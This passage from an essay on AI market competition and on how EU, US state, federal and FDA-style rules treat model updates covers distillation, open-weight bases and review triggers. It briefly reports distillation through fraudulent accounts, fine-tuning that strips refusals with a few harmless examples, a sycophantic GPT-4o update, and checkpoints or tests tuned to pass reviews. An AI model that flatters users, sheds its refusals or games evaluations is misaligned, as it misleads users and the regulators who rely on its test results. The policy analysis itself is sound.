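Allcott and colleagues also tested whether people respond to quality. They paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks and worsened the results for some of them by reversing the order. Those users rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9, so the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points.

Habit and unfamiliarity mattered more. Of the people who accepted $10 to switch to Bing, a third chose to keep it afterwards, many because it was better than they had expected. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. These results weaken the third premise, since a small improvement may attract few users. But they don't make it easier for a challenger to compete, since users can stay with the leader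 because they have never tried anything else.

Software developers switch between language models much more readily. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, publishes how much each model is used every week. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that use of a preview model from the Chinese company Tencent rose by 379% in the first week of September 2026, which put it in first place (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Developers on such a service can change models easily and care a lot about price, so they are not typical of people who use the same chatbot every day.

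### An economic model of learning from customers

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, work out when an entrant can overtake a company that has more data. In their model, a product is worth $s + f(N)$ to a customer. Here $s$ is its value without any learning, and $f(N)$ is what the company has added by learning from $N$ earlier periods of sales. Both companies can sell below cost to win customers and learn from them. The entrant $E$ beats the incumbent $I$ if its product advantage $s_E - s_I$ is at least

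$$\Delta = (1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}\big[f_I(N_I+t)-f_E(N_E+t)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is how much the companies value profit in the next period relative to profit now. The sum compares everything each company would learn if it won from now on, so today's gap is only part of it.

Suppose the incumbent's learning is worth 10 and has stopped growing, while the entrant's starts at 0 and would grow by 2 per period until it reached 12. If the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9, the entrant needs a product that is about 1.6 better before learning is counted, even though its learning is 10 behind today. If $\delta$ is 0.95, an equally good product is enough. But if the entrant's learning would also stop at 10, it needs an advantage of about 1.4 even with the higher $\delta$. So an entrant with less data can win if it has patient investors and can eventually learn more from its data than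 the incumbent did.

Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning *across users*, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning *within users*, where a product adapts to each customer. Training shared weights on feedback is the first kind, and a chatbot's stored memory resembles the second. Learning within users discourages switching because the customer would have to start again with another product. When a product learns in both ways, customers have a reason to choose whichever one they expect others to choose, even if it is free. Chatbots that combine shared training with memory therefore come closer to locking in customers than either feature alone would suggest. In their later article *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright nevertheless argue that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as a telephone system's.

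The model leaves out much of the AI industry. It has two companies, all customers buy from the same one in each period, and neither company pays fixed costs. Real customers often use several chatbots, and training a new base model is very expensive. Klein and colleagues describe a more pessimistic theory by Prüfer and Schottmüller, in which a leader with more data can copy any innovation cheaply. Investors expect this and don't fund challengers, so the leader has little reason to innovate either.

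### What challengers can use instead

The fourth premise is the weakest, because challengers have several partial substitutes for a large user base.

| Substitute | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight base model | General ability without the cost of pretraining | Depends on another company's releases |
| Purchased labels | Judgments on tasks the company chooses | High cost, and judges with no stake in the result |
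| AI feedback | Large numbers of cheap judgments | Errors that the grader cannot see |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's work | Contract terms, and access that can end |
| Specialised product | Real reactions in one field | Little feedback from other fields |

Even very large companies use *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Microsoft used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 as the base for a model that makes quick decisions inside software. Microsoft also sells tools that let business customers rate their agents' work and run reinforcement learning on their own data. If many businesses do this, some of the most valuable feedback will improve their models rather than the leading chatbots.

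*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that access to data is not currently a barrier because developers can buy training data or get it from open sources. This argument is more convincing for text and expert judgments than for live feedback. A company can hire contractors to judge its model's responses, but it can't buy real users' reactions to a checkpoint that nobody has used yet.

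A small user base can provide some of these reactions, such as annoyance at frequent approval requests. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, gave an unfinished version of its SWE-1.6 model to a few users. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that reinforcement learning had raised the model's benchmark score but made it overthink. It also ran so many complex commands that a user might have to approve one every 10 to 20 seconds.

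### What Composer shows about users and base models

Cursor controls its editor and sees how programmers react to Composer, but it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which its rivals can also download. If direct access to users matters more than control of the base model, Cursor should be able to compete with companies that make their own base models.

A specialised company without its own base model came close to the leaders in coding. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a combined index of coding tests, compared with 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in those companies' own coding tools. A task cost 44 cents on average with Composer's fast option and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

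This is better evidence that a company can build on another developer's base model than that user feedback was decisive. Composer learned most of its skills from code and simulated sessions, and live training added only small measured gains. A fair test would give two companies the same base model and computing budget, but give user feedback to only one.

Cursor's plans suggest that the base model matters too. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. The partnership gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor's users probably helped it win these terms, so having users may help a company get access to a better base model.

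Depending on someone else's base model is also risky. Moonshot could stop publishing new weights or fall behind, though it cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

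### Contract terms and the disputes over distillation

Distillation lets a challenger learn from the leader's model instead of from its own users. Search engines offer a precedent. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen in which a smaller Chinese search engine stopped using the market leader's data to suggest queries, and clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%.

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. For example, a business may use Claude to write its advertisements but may not train a rival chatbot on Claude's answers. If a customer breaks these terms, the AI company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it does little to stop someone else from training on the same answers found on a public website. The terms also strengthen the fourth premise,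 because without them competitors could buy model output as a substitute for feedback.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic accepts that distillation itself is legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models. It objects to deception, to breaches of its terms and regional restrictions, and to rivals acquiring abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. It also warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

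US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on September 8, calling distillation the "critical core" of their development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published a longer report on seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that some of them fed their own users' conversations into Claude or secretly passed customers' requests to it. If so, these companies had enough users sending real requests but wanted better answers to train on.

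China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US accusations as groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li add that the agencies' advisory gave no evidence for its claims. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese expert who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect a monopoly. Some American commentators also see a double standard. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, points out that the US government defends AI companies' training on other people's writing as fair use but calls training on those companies' outputs an attack.

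The objection about consistency is strong against the view that learning from someone else's output is always theft, but weaker against the allegations of fake accounts and stolen payment cards, because using those would be wrong regardless of the law on training. Neither side has shown how much the Chinese models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures count exchanges, not improvements. One small clue is that ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

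The leading companies' models may become harder to access. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced a safeguard that stops users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. It also reports that, by mid-October, the US government had not put the accused companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass a bill against AI model theft.

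### What competition authorities have concluded

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the market for foundation models, the general models behind products like ChatGPT, in 2023 and treated the strength of feedback effects as an open question. In its April 2024 update, the authority was more worried about companies that control key inputs, use existing market power to limit choice, or form partnerships with one another, but it made no finding that anyone had broken the law. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the authority to impose rules of conduct on the company. The decision covers the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant.

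US courts have gone further on search data. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on users' interactions, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He also barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already gives rival search engines a right to request such data from the largest ones.

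Economists disagree about what data sharing would achieve. Klein and colleagues consider it necessary but probably not sufficient for more competition, while Allcott and colleagues predict almost no effect on market shares. Hagiu and Wright show that it can hurt consumers. An entrant that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to win customers with low prices now, so the leader can charge more until the sharing begins.

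None of these measures requires AI companies to share chatbot conversations. Sharing them would raise greater privacy problems than sharing clicks, and the recipients would get reactions to another company's model. The data would still have some value, since Jin and colleagues improved a Llama model using complaints people made to ChatGPT.

Vipra and Korinek (2024) expect economies of scale and scope to concentrate the market for the most capable models, with intense competition among less capable ones. Composer fits this forecast and suggests that computing costs protect the leaders at least as much as their feedback does.

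### Does competition shorten testing?

If feedback gave a lasting advantage, a company would lose users and data with every week it spent on testing. The lost data probably matters little. With the illustrative exponent of 0.3, a company that loses one week of feedback out of 26 ends up with an error rate about 1.2% higher in relative terms, such as 10.12% instead of 10%. Losing customers to a rival's launch could do much more harm.

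There is some direct evidence that competition affects testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient, partly automated tests. That same month, OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though this clause covers only severe risks.

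Other cases are less clear. OpenAI has since delayed some models over safety. Chen and Li relay a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model before release, but officials at the institute suspected political pressure from Washington rather than competition. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves little time for testing, but Cursor chose it because training works best on fresh data. The evidence that competition has shortened the testing of major models is therefore credible but limited, and the effect of competition on routine updates remains an inference from companies' incentives.

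## When the law treats an update as a new model

Laws on advanced AI attach most of a developer's duties to an event, such as training a model above a certain size or releasing it. This works for a company that releases a named model twice a year, but much less well for Cursor, whose five-hour update cycle could produce up to 1,752 checkpoints a year. If each checkpoint counted as a new model, Cursor would have to write a new safety report every five hours. If none did, it could still rely in December on an assessment from January, even though it was selling something very different by then.

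### The European Union: one model for life

The EU's AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task. The company that puts such a model on the market, called the provider, must keep its technical documentation up to date. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

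The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that July explaining how these duties apply to updates. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider does to a model after its large pretraining run begins is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. This applies both before and after release, and includes fine-tuning.

If o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis reports, the guidelines would seem to treat them all as one model. That could affect deadlines. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025. Read literally, the lifecycle rule would let a provider claim the later deadline for a new product built on an old base model, though the Commission might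 well reject the argument.

The duties took effect before the Commission could enforce them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, get access to models or order recalls. On that timetable, a general-purpose model released in December 2026 is subject to both the duties and the Commission's powers.

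An update can require a new risk assessment even if the law still treats the model as the same one. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code writes a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, which can happen through further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer or a serious incident. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

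The six-monthly reviews in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also follow the code's timetable for the most capable models. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the law in some other way.

### When someone else modifies the model

A different rule applies to a company that modifies another company's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

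$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Few customers will come close to the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning all the weights of one of these models would reach the threshold only after roughly 5 trillion tokens. A business that fine-tunes on 10 million tokens uses 500,000 times less than that. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

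Cursor is an exception because it did 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, while Moonshot did 15%. That is 5.7 times Moonshot's share and 17 times the threshold. Cursor would therefore count as a provider when it sells Composer in the EU, and later checkpoints would presumably be updates to its own model. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, so Cursor would not have to document how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5.

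### California and New York: "substantially modified"

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a *frontier model* as a general model trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a base model took $8 \times 10^{25}$ calculations and the developer then uses $3 \times 10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning, the updated model is a frontier model, though the base model was not. If a developer keeps training a deployed model, the total could cross the threshold between two checkpoints that no user could tell apart.

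A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

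The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. They must also comply with those frameworks, so a company that promised a report after every major reinforcement-learning run and then skipped one would break the law. But each company chooses its own criteria. It could set a high threshold, or compare each checkpoint only with the one before it, and so might never count any checkpoint in a live loop as substantially modified.

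The statute also does not settle whether changing the system prompt can create a modified version of a model. It defines model weights separately, but it defines an "artificial intelligence model" as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate output, and a prompt could be part of such a system. Even then, most prompt changes would not modify the model "substantially", but one that switched off a safeguard might.

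New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies this approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same computing threshold, requires the same reports and leaves the same phrase undefined.

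| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| Report on a substantially modified model | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment |
| Who sets the criteria for "substantially" | Each large developer | Each large developer |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

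New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The statement covers owners and contact details, not model versions, so an ordinary update would not affect it. More importantly, the state is creating an office that can write rules to implement the act. That office may be able to define "substantially modified", in which case companies could no longer choose their own definition.

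A company has to report a serious incident whichever checkpoint caused it, so the duty to report doesn't depend on whether an update counts as a new model. But Cursor's fastest update cycle would produce 72 checkpoints in the 15 days California allows for a report, so a developer that wants to explain an incident has to keep old checkpoints and records of which one answered each user.

Customers who fine-tune a frontier model will rarely become frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models. Fine-tuning goes further than these uses, but both states define a frontier developer by the computing power it has itself used or intends to use, and a normal fine-tune uses very little.

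### The federal framework

Congress has not passed a law on model updates. The limited federal rules come from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and a framework that the administration has kept private.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) created a classified process for measuring models' cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", and that limited release may come well before the public one.

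The order contains nothing on updates. Its threshold depends on capability, so an updated model could presumably cross it just as a new one could. But nobody outside the process knows whether a developer should resubmit a covered model after changing it. Thirty days is also long enough for 144 checkpoints at Cursor's fastest pace. Officials reviewing a live-trained model for that long would either be studying a version users no longer had or have to ask the company to stop training.

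The White House said on August 3 that it had finalised the framework, but it had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The leading developers attended a White House meeting about the framework the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

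Some critics argue that the framework is not really voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. Conner's evidence is in an earlier article from the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion as Conner, whose think tank is on the left.

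The order itself rules out mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This is a good objection to reading the order as a licensing rule, but a weaker one to Conner's argument, which depends on what happened to Anthropic under export controls, a power the government already had. A company that has watched a rival lose access to its market has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request.

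The known cases all involve launches of named models. If the government reviews only launches, a company could pass review with a modest model and then improve it by post-training. If the government also reviews improvements, it needs a rule for choosing which ones, and developers outside the process can't plan for a rule they haven't seen.

A later agreement may be easier to apply to updates. In September, six companies signed a White House plan on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the plan as continued self-regulation. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities could cover every checkpoint, but a court cannot enforce a "morally binding" promise.

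### Approving changes in advance

Before the order appeared, some officials publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a method for regulating AI systems that keep changing, but it applies only to medical devices.

Normally, the maker of a medical device needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has allowed an alternative, a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan should have three parts. The example here is an invented program that finds lung nodules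 on scans.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retraining on images from new scanners |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks | Detect at least 92% of nodules in a test set kept apart from training |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better results on new scanners, but possible losses on old ones |

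Under the plan, the maker can release a retrained program that detects 94% of the nodules, but not one that detects 90%. The changes also have to keep the device within its intended use. The maker would normally have to apply again if it wanted the program to diagnose heart disease too.

A regulator can accommodate live training by approving a procedure instead of a version. A plan for Composer could specify which kinds of user signal Cursor may train on, which tests every checkpoint must pass and how much the model may change in total before the next full review. That plan could then cover all 1,752 checkpoints. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. If such a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. The Act has no equivalent for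 general-purpose models.

Extending the method to those models would be difficult. A nodule detector has one purpose, and each scan has a correct answer. A chatbot has too many uses for anyone to write a pass mark for each, and the condition "within its intended use" would exclude very little. Chatbot makers also often can't describe the effects of a change in advance. A plan approved just before the sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have included a test for sycophancy, since OpenAI had none.

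Frequent testing also makes a fixed test less effective. If a faulty checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a loop produces 100 faulty checkpoints a year, about five will pass. Developers may also choose training methods that do well on that test. A regulator would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, which takes money and skilled staff.

Advance approval therefore looks most promising for narrow parts of a general model's behaviour, such as refusing to help with weapons. A company could promise that no checkpoint will comply with more than a set share of test requests for such help, and that the training loop will stop automatically if a checkpoint exceeds that limit.

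### Four updates under each set of rules

This table shows how the rules differ for particular updates. In the first three rows, the developer trained the base model itself, and the model is already large enough to fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules and both state laws. In the last row, a customer fine-tunes that model with very little computing power. The state column describes New York's rules from January 2027, and the last column shows what would happen if the FDA's method applied to general-purpose models.

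| Update | EU | California and New York | Federal framework | FDA-style plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily live-trained checkpoint | Same model; new assessment if the risk changes materially | Report only if the company's own criteria call for one | No public rule | Allowed if the plan covers it and it passes the tests |
| Large reinforcement-learning run on an old base | Same model; probably a new assessment before release | Probably a new report by release | Voluntary early access if it meets the secret threshold | Probably a new application |
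| Prompt change | Same model; usually no new assessment | Usually no report, though the wording leaves room for one | No public rule | Depends on the effect, even though the weights are the same |
| Customer's fine-tune | Customer is not a provider | Customer is not a frontier developer | No public rule | Customer may take on a manufacturer's duties |

Whether the law calls an update a new model can mislead readers about how strict the developer's duties are. For the reinforcement-learning run, the EU's duty is stricter than California's, even though the EU defines a new model much more narrowly. The run never produces a new model under EU law, but the developer may have to complete a full assessment before release. In California, the developer can publish its report on the day of the launch, even though the run may well produce a substantially modified version.

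The largest gap is fine-tuning by customers. Cao and colleagues weakened a Llama model's refusals with 1,600 harmless examples, which takes far less computing than any of the thresholds. If the customer trains through the original developer's service, the developer can test the result, and the EU code's duty to respond to material changes in risk might apply. If the customer downloaded the weights, the developer may never learn of the change. Other laws, such as those on product safety, could still apply to what the customer does with the model.

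### What should trigger a new review?

California's law includes a useful standard for comparing possible triggers. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, the law directs it to aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training or deployment.

*Computing power* does well on the first two criteria. A developer knows roughly how much an update will use before training begins, and a number is less open to dispute than the word "substantial". But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous an update is. A tiny fine-tune like Guo and colleagues' can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, while a developer could use millions of times as much computing power to improve translation. A threshold low enough to cover the tiny fine-tune would cover practically every update.

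*Measured capability* is closer to what the laws on catastrophic risk address. An update that lets a model break into well-protected networks deserves a review whether it took a day or a month to train. But measurements depend heavily on how the tester runs the model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle-game scores showed. A company that wanted to avoid a review could test with settings that produce lower scores, and an outsider would need access to the model to detect this. When the threshold is classified, as it is in the federal framework, the public can't check the decision at all.

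A trigger based on *behaviour* would apply if the model acted differently, for example by refusing fewer dangerous requests or agreeing more readily with false claims. Of the four triggers, only this one could directly catch weakened refusals, a harmful system prompt and the GPT-4o update. That update brought no reported leap in capability, and its harms were not the kind that SB 53 or the RAISE Act covers. The EU code gives a regulator stronger grounds to act, because harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. But every update changes some behaviour, usually on purpose. Someone has to decide which changes matter and how large they must be, and people disagree about this far more than about whether a model can write a computer virus. A government that decided which changes count could also use that power to control models' answers about politics.

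*Elapsed time* is the easiest trigger to verify, because anyone can check whether a six-month report is late. It also stops a company from avoiding review by splitting a large change into many small ones. But the schedule stays the same however much the model changes between reviews. A review every six months would almost certainly have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o during the few days it was in use.

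These weaknesses are a reason to use different triggers for different decisions. Computing power is a reasonably good basis for deciding which developers the law should cover, but a bad one for deciding which of their updates matter. For updates, quick automated tests could compare every checkpoint with the last fully reviewed version. A full assessment would be required if the difference was large enough or if six months had passed. The EU code comes closest to this combination, but it relies on the company to recognise that a change is "material".

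Regulators could reduce that reliance without reviewing every update themselves. They could require a company to publish its criteria as numbers, keep a log of each update's test results and let an outside auditor examine a sample. New York's new office may be able to ask for some of this without a new law, since the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting and publication requirements.
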